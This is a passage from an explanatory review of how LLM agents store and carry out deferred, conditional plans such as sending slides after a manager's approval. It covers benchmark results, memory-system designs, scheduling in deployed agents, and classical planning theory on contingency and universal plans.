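| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 92.8% | 64.1% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 gave nearly all the reminders it should have, but it also gave a reminder in more than half of the negative cases, where none was needed. These errors have little effect on the overall score because only 289 of the 1,265 tasks are negative. A model that gave the reminder every time would score 77%, higher than every model tested except GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on.

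*TriggerBench* describes a trade-off in which more proactive models give too many reminders. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 fits that description, but the effect of reasoning within GPT-5.2 does not. More reasoning made GPT-5.2 much better at the overloaded cases and left its false alarms about the same, so a model can evidently get better at noticing triggers without this trade-off.

The instructions probably caused some of the false alarms. In the standard prompt, the researchers told the models that a heads-up was better than letting the user forget. In a follow-up on 260 of the tasks, they told GPT-5.2 that false alarms would count heavily against it. Its success on negative cases rose from 42% to 55%, but its success on overloaded cases fell from 92% to 57%. They also told GPT-4o to be hyper-vigilant, and its success rose from 19% to 65% on overloaded cases but fell from 88%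 to 53% on negative cases. Which error is worse depends on the task. An unnecessary reminder takes up a few seconds of the user's time, whereas the user can't take back slides that were sent without the manager's approval.

### Knowing a fact and acting on it

A model that fails to give a reminder may have lost the fact the reminder depends on. To check this, the researchers ended some of the same conversations with a direct question, such as where the user had put the cello they took in a taxi. They also padded the conversations with unrelated dialogue. GPT-4o answered at least 98% of the questions correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. But when it had to give the reminder unprompted, its success rate fell from over 90% in conversations with only the two relevant turns to under 40% at 100,000 tokens. The success rate of the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B fell from 96% to 44%.

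GPT-4o had therefore not lost the fact in any ordinary sense. But the model can tell what to look for from a question about the cello, and not from "I've arrived." One type of task supports this explanation, because its trigger has a lot in common with the user's earlier rule. For example, the user set a rule against takeout orders over $50 and later asked for an $85 sushi platter. GPT-4o still gave the right reminder in about 90% of these tasks at 100,000 tokens. The decline also varies by model. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort still succeeded in 92.6% of clean positive cases at 40,000 tokens.

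Demanding work between the fact and the trigger also seems to reduce how often the model gives reminders. *TriggerBench* had the Qwen model solve a competition mathematics problem in the middle of each conversation and kept its full reasoning in the text. The model then gave about 76% of the reminders after short solutions of around 3,000 tokens, but only 40% after the longest ones of around 50,000. Among solutions of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, it gave 47% of the reminders when its answer was right and 38% when it was wrong. *TriggerBench* takes this difference as a sign of how much spare capacity the model had. However, the wrong answers may have come mostly from a few problems whose long, muddled solutions were especially distracting.

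An explicit request makes a reminder much more likely. In tasks about keeping track of objects and situations, GPT-4.1 gave the reminder in 57% of clean cases when the user only mentioned the fact, and in 100% when the user also asked for a reminder. At 40,000 tokens, these rates fell to 31% and 81%.

If nobody asks for a reminder, the model has no deferred plan unless it makes one itself, and it may have seen no reason to. Many failures in the standard version of the test could therefore be failures to form a plan rather than failures to carry one out. The version with explicit requests is a better test of deferred plans. In that version, GPT-4.1 still missed 40% of reminders, even in short conversations, when the user added an unrelated request at the critical moment.

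Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, separated memory from action in a similar way, with newer models. A user gave the model a standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then asked questions that invited longer answers. After 3 to 12 turns, the researchers split the conversation into two copies, asking the model to restate the rule in one and giving it the next task in the other. In 88.6% of the cases where the model failed to follow the rule, it could restate it in the other copy.

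However, failures were rare for most of the seven models. DeepSeek-v4-Flash scored 100% and GPT-5.4-mini 98.4%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 62.4% and accounted for more than half of the roughly 79 failures in 875 answers. An answer also failed if it followed the rule but did the immediate task badly, so not all of the failures were lapses in following the rule. A rule that applies to every answer is also more like a policy than a deferred plan.

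### Formatting instructions under load

Some formatting instructions have to wait, though only until the end of an answer. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models prompts that combined a writing task with a formatting instruction, such as writing an article entirely in capital letters. She added further work to the same prompt, such as quiz questions, mathematics problems or an article to summarise. Short programs checked whether the answers followed the instruction.

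In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the ordinary prompt and the second for a version with a reminder.

| Added work | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| One quiz question | 82.2% / 93.3% | 83.0% / 92.2% | 87.8% / 92.2% |
| One mathematics problem | 83.6% / 94.8% | 78.5% / 91.5% | 81.9% / 90.0% |
| Five mathematics problems | 66.7% / 92.6% | 72.2% / 100% | 70.4% / 98.1% |
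| An article to summarise | 77.5% / 98.4% | 78.9% / 100% | 86.8% / 100% |

Without the reminder, compliance fell by 1 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model and the added work. Instructions about how to end the answer were among the worst affected. When the prompt included one mathematics problem, DeepSeek's success at ending with a required phrase fell by 50 points, and that of the other two models fell by 17 points each. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words hardly changed. Mittal suggests that this is because the model has to follow a ban with every word it writes, but can add a closing phrase only after hundreds of tokens of other work. Each type of instruction had only six prompts, so the figures for individual types are rough.

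Some of these failures may be misunderstandings rather than lapses of memory. One prompt asked for a rap song that ended with "Peace!" and no words after it, and then for a summary of a news article. The model ended the song correctly and then wrote the summary, which the checking program counted as a failure. In another case the model gave three names as bullet points, as instructed, and then used dashes to set out its arithmetic, so the program counted seven bullet points. In both cases the model seems to have applied the instruction to the first task only, which is a reasonable way to read the prompt.

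The version with the reminder removes this ambiguity, which makes its success hard to interpret. It puts the formatting instruction under a heading that marks it as important and reminds the model at the end to follow it. It also drops the original writing task, so the model has only the added work to do. With one mathematics problem, the average answer was about half as long as before. Mittal acknowledges that she did not test the parts of the new prompt separately.

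A later experiment in the same paper better isolates the reminder's effect by comparing prompts that differed only in whether they ended with a reminder. Each prompt had one to five formatting instructions. The reminder raised the share of answers that followed every instruction by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. Each combination of conditions had only ten prompts, and in some combinations the reminder made compliance worse. Most of the recovery in the first experiment therefore probably came from the clearer and shorter task.

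### How far do these tests measure storage?

In nearly all of these experiments, the instruction is still in the model's input when the time comes to act. Mittal used single prompts, and the long-context models in *TriggerBench* received the whole conversation. Zhao and Wu describe their baseline on PM-Bench as reasoning from the dialogue in its context, and DeepSeek-Chat scored 67.7% that way.

PM-Bench also lists the open errands on the menu at every step, so the agent can see what it might have to do and mainly has to work out when to do it. Some menu entries even include the trigger, such as "Take antibiotic at breakfast". Errands disappear from the menu once the agent has done them. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* points out that an agent therefore cannot repeat a finished errand, so the test cannot detect the commission errors that psychologists study in people.

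An agent could therefore do well on these tests just by habitually rereading the text and acting on it. Most failures in these studies are lapses in this habit. The request is in the text, but the agent doesn't connect it with what has just happened or doesn't check whether anything has happened.

Storage may matter more for small models. Gemma-E2B, which can run on a phone or laptop, scored 4.2% on PM-Bench from the dialogue alone. Zhao and Wu attribute the low score to prompts longer than the model can use reliably. It scored 66.2% when their software kept a list of its pending errands. The software also decided which errands to show the model and prompted it to check hidden channels, so better storage accounts for only part of the gain.

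To test storage directly, researchers could delete the 9:00 request from the assistant's context at 9:05 and leave only the notes it had chosen to write. They could then check whether it sent the slides at 15:00, and whether an identical assistant with the full conversation did. If only the first assistant failed, over many such errands, the fault would lie in what it had stored.

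## What must memory hold for a plan to be carried out later?

If the assistant had nothing left of the 9:00 conversation except a note to itself, "Send the slides" would be too short. The assistant would not know when to send them, and afterwards it would not know that the job was finished. A sufficient note has five parts:

| Part | In the slides example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
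| Trigger | The manager approves the slides | The assistant sends them too early or never |
| Action or goal | Send them to the client | The approval arrives and the assistant does not know what to do about it |
| Status | Pending, done or cancelled | The assistant sends them twice, or after the user has called it off |
| Supporting evidence | The 9:00 message and any later changes | The assistant cannot check which slides the user meant, or whether the user asked at all |
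| Recurrence | Once | The assistant sends slides after every approval, or sends a weekly report only once |

Status and recurrence show what stage a plan has reached. A plan starts as pending, and the user may change or cancel it before the agent acts on it. Once the agent has acted, a one-off plan is done, while a recurring one goes back to pending.

### Form, Revise, Filter, Decide

Zhao and Wu built the first three parts into their Prospective Intention Store, published in September 2026. Each record is a triple (φ, α, σ), where φ is the trigger, α the action and σ the status. An action is due when σ is "pending" and the evidence so far satisfies φ. Ordinary code keeps the records, and a language model handles the steps that require reading text.

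At each step, the software runs four operations. At 9:00, the Form operation turns the user's request into the record (manager approves, send slides to client, pending).

At 11:00 the message about revisions arrives. In the Revise step, the model judges whether the message reschedules a pending item (which would change its trigger), overrides its action, or cancels it. This message does none of these. The Filter step then drops records that cannot be due, such as those set for another day. It keeps the slides record because the approval might be in an inbox that the assistant has not opened. In the Decide step, the model can ask to open the inbox before choosing which actions are due. It finds no approval and sends nothing.

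Suppose the user writes at 13:00 that the manager is away and a deputy will approve the slides instead. Revise changes the record to (deputy approves, send slides to client, pending). At 15:00, Decide finds the deputy's approval and selects the action, and the code changes the status to "done". If a second copy of the approval arrives at 15:10, Filter drops the record, so the client does not get the slides twice.

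On PM-Bench, the store raised DeepSeek-Chat's score from 67.7% to 82.9%. The model missed two of the nine errands that an update had changed, down from five, and none of the seven that carried over from an earlier day, down from four. False alarms rose from five to seven. With the store, the week took 16.4 minutes to run instead of 1.3, and the model took in at least two and a half times as much input.

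The small model Gemma-E2B rose from 4.2% to 66.2% with the store but still missed seven of the nine changed errands. A small model seems able to fill in a record more reliably than it can correct one. Zhao and Wu have not yet tested the four operations separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

### Choosing the action when the time comes

PRO-MEMORY, which Bei and colleagues published in November 2026, stores a record with an identifier, a goal, an optional condition, a mark for "once" or "recurring", and links to the messages that support the goal. The record does not include an action. PRO-MEMORY tracks status by membership in the pending set instead of a status field.

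When something new happens, the software picks out up to eight pending goals that it might affect. For each goal, a language model reads the linked messages alongside the new one and gives one of five verdicts: act, wait, look something up, already satisfied, or no longer wanted. The model chooses an action only if the verdict is "act". A one-off goal leaves the pending set when the agent issues the action, so the goal stays pending if the agent drops the proposal. The action can still fail after the goal is removed, for example if the email with the client's slides bounces.

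The two systems also treat changes differently. PRO-MEMORY keeps the original condition unchanged. When the user says that the deputy will approve the slides, it links that message to the record, and the model works out the current condition from both messages each time. This is slower than reading one corrected trigger, but a mistaken correction cannot destroy the original request. Neither system has a status for a shelved plan, such as the assistant's download link.

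PRO-MEMORY improved the PM-Bench scores of all five models that Bei and colleagues tested. The middle column is for ordinary retrieval memory, which searches saved text for passages similar to the current input and adds them to the prompt.

| Model | No memory | Retrieval memory | PRO-MEMORY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2% | 66.2% | 76.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.6% | 47.9% | 73.2% |
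| GPT-4o | 47.8% | 52.0% | 70.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 51.8% | 60.7% | 76.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 42.2% | 55.4% | 70.7% |

The comparison was not quite even because, with the two Claude models, only PRO-MEMORY received and learned from the scorer's feedback after each simulated day. In repeated runs with three models, PRO-MEMORY beat the strongest other method by an average of 3.9 points with this feedback and 1.9 without it.

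Bei and colleagues also switched off parts of the system. When they deleted all pending goals at every new event, the two Claude models lost only about 2 points. When they replaced the linked messages with the most recent ones, Haiku lost 8.5 points and its false alarms more than doubled. On this test, finding the right evidence mattered more than keeping a list of goals, probably because PM-Bench provides a menu of open errands that contains much of the same information. An agent without such a menu would presumably lose more points if its goals were deleted.

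### Early or late?

Fixing the action at 9:00 has some advantages. The assistant can notice that it lacks the client's address while the user is still there to ask. The user can check the record to see what the assistant will do. At 15:00 the model only has to recognise the approval, which suits a small model or one that must respond quickly.

Waiting to choose the method lets an assistant adapt when circumstances change. If the client writes at 14:00 that their mail server rejects attachments, an assistant that stored the goal "get the slides to the client" can use a download link, while one that stored "email the slides" will fail unless somebody changes the record. But choosing late also gives the model more room for error. It might, for example, put confidential slides behind a link that anyone can open, without the user's agreement.

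The published scores cannot settle this, because the two systems ran on different models and PM-Bench supplies the possible actions. Choosing the action late is more useful on ProactiveBench, the other test that Bei and colleagues used, where an agent watches someone write or code and has to offer help in its own words. PRO-MEMORY raised Sonnet's F1, which combines precision and recall, from 17% to 74% on that test. But the action could hardly have been fixed in advance there, so the result is weak evidence about errands like the slides.

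A record could hold both the goal and a provisional action, and the agent could reconsider the action only if something relevant had changed. Including the action would also keep the record a plan. By the definitions in the first section, a condition attached only to an outcome is a goal, and the agent still has all its planning to do when the condition is met.

### Why retrieval helped one model and hurt another

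Plain retrieval memory lowered DeepSeek-Chat's score on PM-Bench from 67.7% to 46.5% in Zhao and Wu's experiment. On the same simulated week, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 52.2% to 66.2% in the experiment by Bei and colleagues.

With retrieval, DeepSeek's false alarms rose from 5 to 46. Sonnet's barely changed, from 18 to 17, and Sonnet completed 49 errands on time instead of 35. Retrieval apparently prompted DeepSeek mostly to act at the wrong time, but reminded Sonnet of requests it would otherwise have missed.

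This could depend on what each model already had in its context. DeepSeek's baseline reasoned from the dialogue in its context, so a search would largely return text it already had, including requests that the user had since changed. Zhao and Wu blame such outdated notes for the false alarms. Sonnet may have had a lower baseline because it could see less of the earlier conversation, in which case retrieval supplied text it lacked. The two teams also used different retrieval software. The model matters too, since Haiku gained only 2 points from retrieval in the same set-up as Sonnet, and its false alarms rose from 46 to 60. Running DeepSeek and Sonnet with the full conversation and with a shortened one would show how much of the difference comes from context.

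### Triggers that do not resemble the plan

Even with a short context, similarity is a poor guide to whether a plan is due. The 11:00 message discusses the slides at length and closely resembles the 9:00 request, but the assistant should not act on it. The manager's approval might read "Fine by me", which barely resembles the request. A search that ranks messages by similarity would wrongly place the 11:00 message above the approval.

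Bei and colleagues describe a case of the first kind. An agent had to call an insurance desk at a set time. Two memory systems retrieved the intention when a related topic came up before that time, and the agent proposed the call too soon. After the user cancelled the call, one of the two systems led the agent to propose it again.

*T-Mem* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with the second kind. In its example, a user mentions that a colleague has a serious seafood allergy, and a month later asks where to take the team for dinner. The two messages share almost no wording. When T-Mem stores a memory, it therefore has a language model describe situations in which that memory might matter, such as choosing a restaurant. Later searches compare new messages with these descriptions as well as with the memory itself.

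Guo and colleagues used one set of questions about long conversations and another in which the question and the relevant memory have little surface resemblance:

| System | Ordinary questions | Little resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, a retrieval memory | 64.9% | 15.8% |
| HyperMem, a memory that links related facts | 77.0% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o, reading the whole conversation | 66.1% | 21.1% |
| T-Mem | 80.3% | 74.8% |

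GPT-4o used no search, yet its score fell almost as far as Mem0's, so similarity search cannot be the whole problem. Even with the allergy in its input, a model still has to connect it to dinner. Writing the connection down in advance seems to help with both that step and the search.

*TriggerBench* showed that finding a memory is different from acting on it at the right time. On PM-Bench, T-Mem averaged 60.0% across the five models, compared with 56.4% for plain retrieval and 73.2% for PRO-MEMORY.

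### Planning for opportunities

Planning researchers in the 1980s and 1990s studied the closely related problem of how an agent that has put a goal aside can notice a later chance to achieve it. Brand and Birnbaum (1990), in *Noticing Opportunities in a Rich Environment*, argue that the plan must already be in memory, in enough detail for the agent to quickly compare the plan's conditions with the world. An agent may have thousands of possible plans, and opportunities can disappear quickly. If the agent had to work out from scratch what each object might be good for, it would usually act too late.

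Besides saving effort, a stored plan can help an agent notice an opportunity it would otherwise miss. Someone who has never thought of fixing a poster with chewing gum may walk past a packet of gum without realising there is anything to plan, so being able to replan would not help them.

How the agent files the plan matters. *Opportunistic Memory* (Hammond, 1989) describes a model that places blocked goals in memory and reactivates them as a by-product of understanding what is going on. One such program, TRUCKER, scheduled deliveries. If it received an order for the Sears Tower in Chicago when no truck was near, it attached the order to its representation of the tower. When a truck later passed, recognising the tower reactivated the order. In *Opportunistic memory and visual search* (Converse and Hammond, 1991), the features used for filing must both predict the opportunity and be ones the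 agent is likely to come across in its normal activity.

Lawrence Birnbaum and Gregg Collins proposed in 1984 that each suspended goal keeps independently checking the world for opportunities. For example, someone looking for food in the wild jumps over a stream and realises that it would also satisfy their thirst, though they had made no plan involving streams. In *Predictive Encoding*, Patalano, Seifert and Hammond (1993) object that this would take far too much computation with many goals and objects, and that it wrongly implies that people notice every opportunity.

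They tested their own view on 128 students, who imagined snooping in a friend's room and running into problems, such as getting a ring stuck on a finger. Some students thought up solutions in advance, some read one suggested solution per problem, and some did neither. Later the students read about objects, such as a jar of Vaseline, and wrote down any earlier goal each object could help with.

| Group | Recalled the goal from an object in their plan | Recalled it from another object |
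|---|---|---|
| Thought up their own solutions | 96% | 74% |
| Read a suggested solution | 81% | 77% |
| Made no plan | – | 74% |

The difference between 96% and 74% may overstate the support for filing plans under their opportunities, because students probably thought of the most obvious objects themselves, and those would have been good reminders anyway. In the group with suggested solutions, the experimenters chose the objects, which avoids this problem, and the difference was only 4 points.

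The 74% for unplanned objects also counts against the strongest version of the theory, that people recognise only the opportunities they have anticipated. However, the booklet asked about every object, so the students knew to look for a use. Someone absorbed in other work would probably do worse. A stored plan evidently makes an opportunity easier to recognise, though people can often recognise one without a plan if something prompts them to look.

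T-Mem's descriptions of future situations serve much the same purpose as TRUCKER's link to the Sears Tower, and both depend on someone predicting the occasion correctly. As a safeguard, *Preemptive Strategies for Overcoming the Forgetting of Goals* proposes that agents retrieve and rehearse suspended goals from time to time, or when there are signs that an opportunity is near.

### Who checks for the trigger?

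A complete record is useless if nothing retrieves it. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) gave a coding agent a memory containing four notes relevant to its task, tools to read them, and instructions that recommended using them. The agent did not open the memory once in 114 turns.

In two other runs, the surrounding software delivered the notes. One note had a warning about a particular file, and the software inserted it when the agent first touched that file, about 20 seconds into one run and 7 minutes into the other. In 75 recorded checks, the software never inserted a note at the wrong time. We can learn little from only three runs about how often agents in general ignore their notes, but the runs do show that a simple rule can deliver a note reliably when software can test the trigger exactly, as it can with a file name. Such a rule could not cover every way a manager might approve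 some slides.

Saha also tested what survives when a conversation grows too long for the model's input and the software replaces the older part with a summary. Ten facts that the agent had read once disappeared at the first summary, and they were missing after 106 of 108 summaries. When the software kept the same facts outside the conversation, it delivered them again after all 138 summaries in another run. The facts were arbitrary details, such as a rollback deadline, with no bearing on the agent's current work. A summary might well be more likely to keep a user's request, but an agent that relies on this risks losing the request at every summary.

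### Four ways to wake a plan

Software can look for a trigger constantly, look at intervals, set a timer, or subscribe to an event so that another program sends word when it happens. For an approval that arrives at 15:00, these compare as follows:

| Method | Checks from 9:00 to 15:00 | Delay after the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant checking, every 15 seconds | 1,440 | Seconds | Cost |
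| Periodic checks, every 30 minutes | 12 | Up to 30 minutes | Can miss a notice that disappears |
| Timer | 1 | None, if the time is right | Nobody knows when the approval will come |
| Event subscription | One for each new message | Almost none | The inbox must be able to send alerts |

The best interval for periodic checks depends on how much a check and a delay cost. If the wait lasts W hours, a check every T hours costs k, and each hour of delay costs d, the expected total is about

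kW/T + dT/2,

because the approval arrives halfway between two checks on average. This is lowest when T = √(2kW/d). With W = 6, k = 1 and d = 12, the assistant should check once an hour, at a total cost of 12. Checking every half hour or every two hours would cost 15. The formula assumes that extra checks do no harm, but in Liu and Gabriel's experiment, nudging models at fixed intervals also led them to act more often when nothing was due.

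Constant checking becomes practical if something that needs less compute than a language model does it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, cite a desktop assistant that by default runs a language model every 15 seconds to decide whether to offer help. They used a small network for this decision instead. It takes about 11 milliseconds per event on a server and calls the language model only when help seems worthwhile. Averaged over 14 language models, F1 was 3.2 points higher with the network than when the language model responded to every event. But the network learned when people in general welcome help. It has no access to a particular user's conditions, so it could not detect by itself that the slides are now due.

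### Scheduled tasks in deployed agents

Agents already on the market offer several of these methods. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, a guide to its coding agent Claude Code, describes tasks that repeat a prompt at intervals, for instance to check whether a long build has finished. For reacting to events as they happen, it recommends a different feature, which lets a testing system report a failure to the session. For a one-time reminder, Claude sets an exact hour and minute, and the task deletes itself after running. This deletion serves the same purpose as a status field, because it prevents the task from running twice.

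The agent software OpenClaw has a scheduler for exact timing and a periodic "heartbeat" for approximate timing. Its documentation recommends the scheduler for reminders and reports, and the heartbeat for checking inboxes and calendars, where the full context of the session helps the agent. The scheduler also accepts signals from other programs. An earlier version of the *Automation* guide also listed "inferred commitments", an experimental feature that picked out follow-ups from conversations without anyone scheduling them. Version 2026.8.1 no longer has this feature. With a scheduler alone, somebody has to recognise a request as a deferred plan and enter it. In Zhao and Wu's system, Form does this.

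Where the software keeps a task determines what the task can survive. Claude Code's in-session loops end with the session, whereas tasks on Anthropic's servers run even when the user's computer is off. If the user restarts the laptop at noon, a loop checking for the manager's approval will no longer be running at 15:00. A task on the server will still run, but it cannot open a slide file that exists only on the laptop.

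A task that will run after its conversation ends must also be stored with its context. Nous Research's *Automate Anything with Cron*, a guide to the company's Hermes Agent, warns that scheduled jobs start in a fresh session with no memory of the chat, so the prompt must include everything the agent needs. In one of its examples, a short script checks a web page for changes before the model runs, then gives the model the results. For the slides, a similar script could check for new messages from the manager. The stored prompt would need to name the file and the client, explain what counts as approval, and tell the agent to cancel the job once it has sent the slides.

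## What must a world model predict for deferred and conditional plans?

Anyone who writes a prompt at 9:00 for a job that will run at 15:00 has to guess what the agent will find by then. A planner that works ahead has to guess its start state in the same way, whereas a decision-time planner can observe it. Background planning only partly prepares an agent for this. Dyna-Q, for instance, plans from states it has already visited, but the slides assistant has never been in a state where this manager has approved these slides.

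According to John Pollock, planning theorists have traditionally made their problems tractable by assuming that the planner knows everything relevant when it starts, and that nothing important happens except through the agent's own actions. The slides break both assumptions, because the approval is an outside event and nobody knows at 9:00 whether it will come. The assistant's world model has to fill several gaps:

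| What the model must predict | In the slides example | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which situations may arise | The manager may approve, refuse or ask for changes | The assistant has no plan for a refusal |
| Whether the agent will notice the trigger | The manager may reply by email, or may phone the user | The assistant waits for an email that never comes |
| Which preconditions will still hold | The file stays where it is and the client's address still works | The sending fails |
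| How much time will pass | The approval comes before the client's meeting | The slides arrive late |
| What the agent will be able to do and know | The assistant can open the file, but the user is on a flight | The assistant has a question that nobody can answer |

### Why triggers help

Suppose the assistant tried to forecast the whole day in 50 steps, and got each step right with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The whole forecast would be right with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With 100 steps, that probability would fall to about 13%.

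A plan to send the slides at step 50 depends on the part of this forecast about the approval. A plan to send them "when the manager approves" only needs certain facts to hold at that moment, such as that the file exists and the mail server works. The assistant does not have to predict when the approval will come or what will happen first. If the plan needs five such facts and each holds with probability 0.98, the plan succeeds about 90% of the time.

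This comparison makes triggers look slightly better than they are. Most errors in a forecast of the whole day would be harmless, since they would concern things like a colleague's lunch. A trigger also brings risks of its own. Let E be the event that the approval comes in time, N that the assistant notices it, and F that the necessary facts hold. Then

P(success) = P(E) × P(N | E) × P(F | E, N).

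If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the plan succeeds about 65% of the time. Perfect knowledge of the file and the mail server would raise this to at most 72%, even if the assistant could use it to prevent every failure involving them. An event subscription that never missed the approval would raise it to 81%.

The formula also shows that the model has to predict what holds *given* the trigger, which can differ from what usually holds. Take the plan "if the train is cancelled, catch the bus". Suppose the bus has free seats on 98% of ordinary days but on only 30% of days when the train is cancelled, because other train passengers also switch to the bus. If cancellations happen on 5% of days, the bus has seats on about 95% of days overall. A traveller who relied on that figure would greatly overestimate the chance of getting a seat when the plan is needed.

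### How many conditional plans are there?

A plan that must respond to several possible observations needs branches. Kaelbling and colleagues (1998) represent such a plan as a policy tree. The top node gives the first action. Each observation that may follow leads to a different node on the next level, which gives the next action, and so on for T steps.

With O possible observations after each action, the tree has 1 + O + O² + … + O^(T−1) nodes, which equals (O^T − 1)/(O − 1). Each node can hold any of A actions, so, as *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) sets out, the number of different trees is

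A^((O^T − 1)/(O − 1)).

With three actions and two observations, the numbers grow as follows:

| Steps | Nodes in each tree | Possible trees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 |
| 5 | 31 | About 618 trillion |

A good world model reduces these numbers by ruling out observations. *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) describes robots that have just turned away from a building's entrance door. They are very unlikely to see the door in the next step, so there is little point in planning for that observation. If the model could exclude one of the two observations at every step after the first, a four-step tree would need 7 nodes instead of 15, and there would be 2,187 trees to consider instead of 14 million.

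An agent needs its world model to choose a tree, but not to follow one. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the agent can take the branch for each observation it makes, without updating its beliefs about the world. A simple device with no world model could therefore follow a stored tree, as long as the device could recognise the observations.

An agent can also compare trees before it knows where it will start. If V(s) is the value of following a tree from state s, its value from a belief b is the average Σ b(s)V(s) over the possible states. Suppose the assistant is considering what to do at 15:00, with these invented values:

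| Plan | Value if the manager has approved | Value if not |
|---|---|---|
| Send at once | 10 | 4 |
| Open the inbox, and send only if the approval is there | 9 | 7 |
| Wait an hour, then send regardless | 9 | 6.3 |

The assistant can discard the last plan, since opening the inbox is never worse and sometimes better. If b is the probability that the manager has approved, sending at once is worth 4 + 6b and opening the inbox is worth 7 + 2b, so sending at once is better only when b is above 75%. The assistant can store both plans with the 75% boundary, so it doesn't have to predict at 9:00 how confident it will be at 15:00. Kaelbling and colleagues report that an agent can usually discard many trees, as the assistant discards the last plan here, though it may have to generate a very large number of them first.

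### Planning for every situation

Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed a planner that does not need to predict the start state. It receives only a goal and produces a "universal plan", which gives a suitable reaction for each situation the planner anticipates. The world's behavior then determines which reactions the robot uses.

Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that such plans would be far too large. If a robot has n independent yes-or-no sensors, it can meet 2ⁿ situations. Even if it only has to decide whether or not to act, there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible universal plans. Ginsberg compared this with the number of electronic circuits that could represent them. In a circuit with g gates, each gate has two inputs and is one of 16 types, and each input comes from another gate or a sensor. There are therefore at most

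16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1)

circuits with one output. Unless g is very large, there are not enough circuits to go round. By this formula, most universal plans need at least about 63 gates for 10 sensors, 31,000 for 20 sensors and 20 million for 30 sensors.

The argument concerns an average plan, but useful plans may be much simpler. Ginsberg doubted that they are, and gave the example of a baby who keeps moving someone's building blocks. The builder might carry two blocks at once or shut the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice may depend on whose baby it is.

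Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that Ginsberg's argument against universal plans would also show that vision and business data processing are impossible, since both have huge numbers of possible inputs. Both are feasible because their inputs have structure. Ginsberg had suggested that a universal plan would struggle to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", because over 360,000 situations are possible. Chapman wrote a program, Blockhead, that copies a stack of blocks from any of the roughly 10⁵⁶ arrangements of 45 blocks, using 152 gates to make its decisions.

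Blockhead uses a few visual markers to keep its place. It finds the bottom block of the stack it has to copy, then a loose block with the same letter. It moves anything on top of that block to the table, puts the block in position and goes on to the next letter. It never represents where the other blocks are, because their positions don't affect what it should do.

The count of 152 gates excludes the visual system, which finds a block with a given letter on request. Ginsberg had complained that an earlier solution relied on similarly convenient sensors, but Chapman argued that human vision offers comparable operations, at least for colours. The example still shows that a plan can be much smaller than the number of possible situations suggests. The right moment to send the slides likewise depends on very little of what happens in the office that day.

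The dispute over universal plans matters less for stored plans than it may seem. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) treats universal plans as a store of ready-made reactions, which takes more space but saves time. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) distinguishes plans that cover all situations from those that cover only some and mainly store the results of earlier planning. A conditional plan for the slides covers only some situations, and Ginsberg's original article explicitly allowed that an agent could plan for all reasonably likely contingencies.

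In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Bäckström replaced the counting argument with a proof. They showed that, for some families of planning problems, no universal plan can be at once small, quick to use and certain to reach the goal whenever the goal can be reached. A plan is small and quick if its size and running time grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that the polynomial hierarchy, a structure in complexity theory, does not collapse, which most experts believe.

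A table of every situation is enough if the plan can be enormous. If the plan can be slow, the agent can instead use a short program that replans from scratch in every situation, provided that it always finds a shortest plan. Jonsson and Bäckström give an abstract example of what can otherwise go wrong. In an everyday version, someone wants to leave the house, and their planner recommends switching the hall light off and leaving if it is on, or switching it on and leaving if it is off. Both plans work, but a person who takes only the first step and then replans will flick the switch forever. They would get out if they kept the first plan until it was finished.

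### Preparing only some branches

An agent that cannot plan for every contingency has to choose which ones to plan for. Cassandra, the program described in *Planning for Contingencies*, adds actions to its plans to find out which contingency has arisen, but it does not use probabilities or evaluate whether an outcome is worth planning for.

By the cost formula for stored plans, a branch is worth preparing if the loss it is expected to prevent is greater than the cost of preparing it. Suppose each branch costs 1 to prepare and would prevent the whole loss:

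| What may happen | Chance | Loss if the assistant has no branch ready | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager asks for small changes | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
| The email bounces minutes before the client's meeting | 5% | 60 | 3.0 |
| The manager is ill and nobody else has permission to approve | 4% | 40 | 1.6 |

Every problem is worth preparing for except the most likely one, which the assistant can easily deal with at the time. One method of contingency planning applies this principle by starting with a single plan that will probably succeed, adding branches for the most critical outcomes, and leaving the rest to replanning. The world model therefore has to predict both how likely each problem is and how hard it will be to recover from.

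*Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (Meuleau and Smith, 2003) presents an algorithm that finds the best plan with no more than a fixed number of branches. If the plan can have only one branch, the assistant should prepare for the bounced email.

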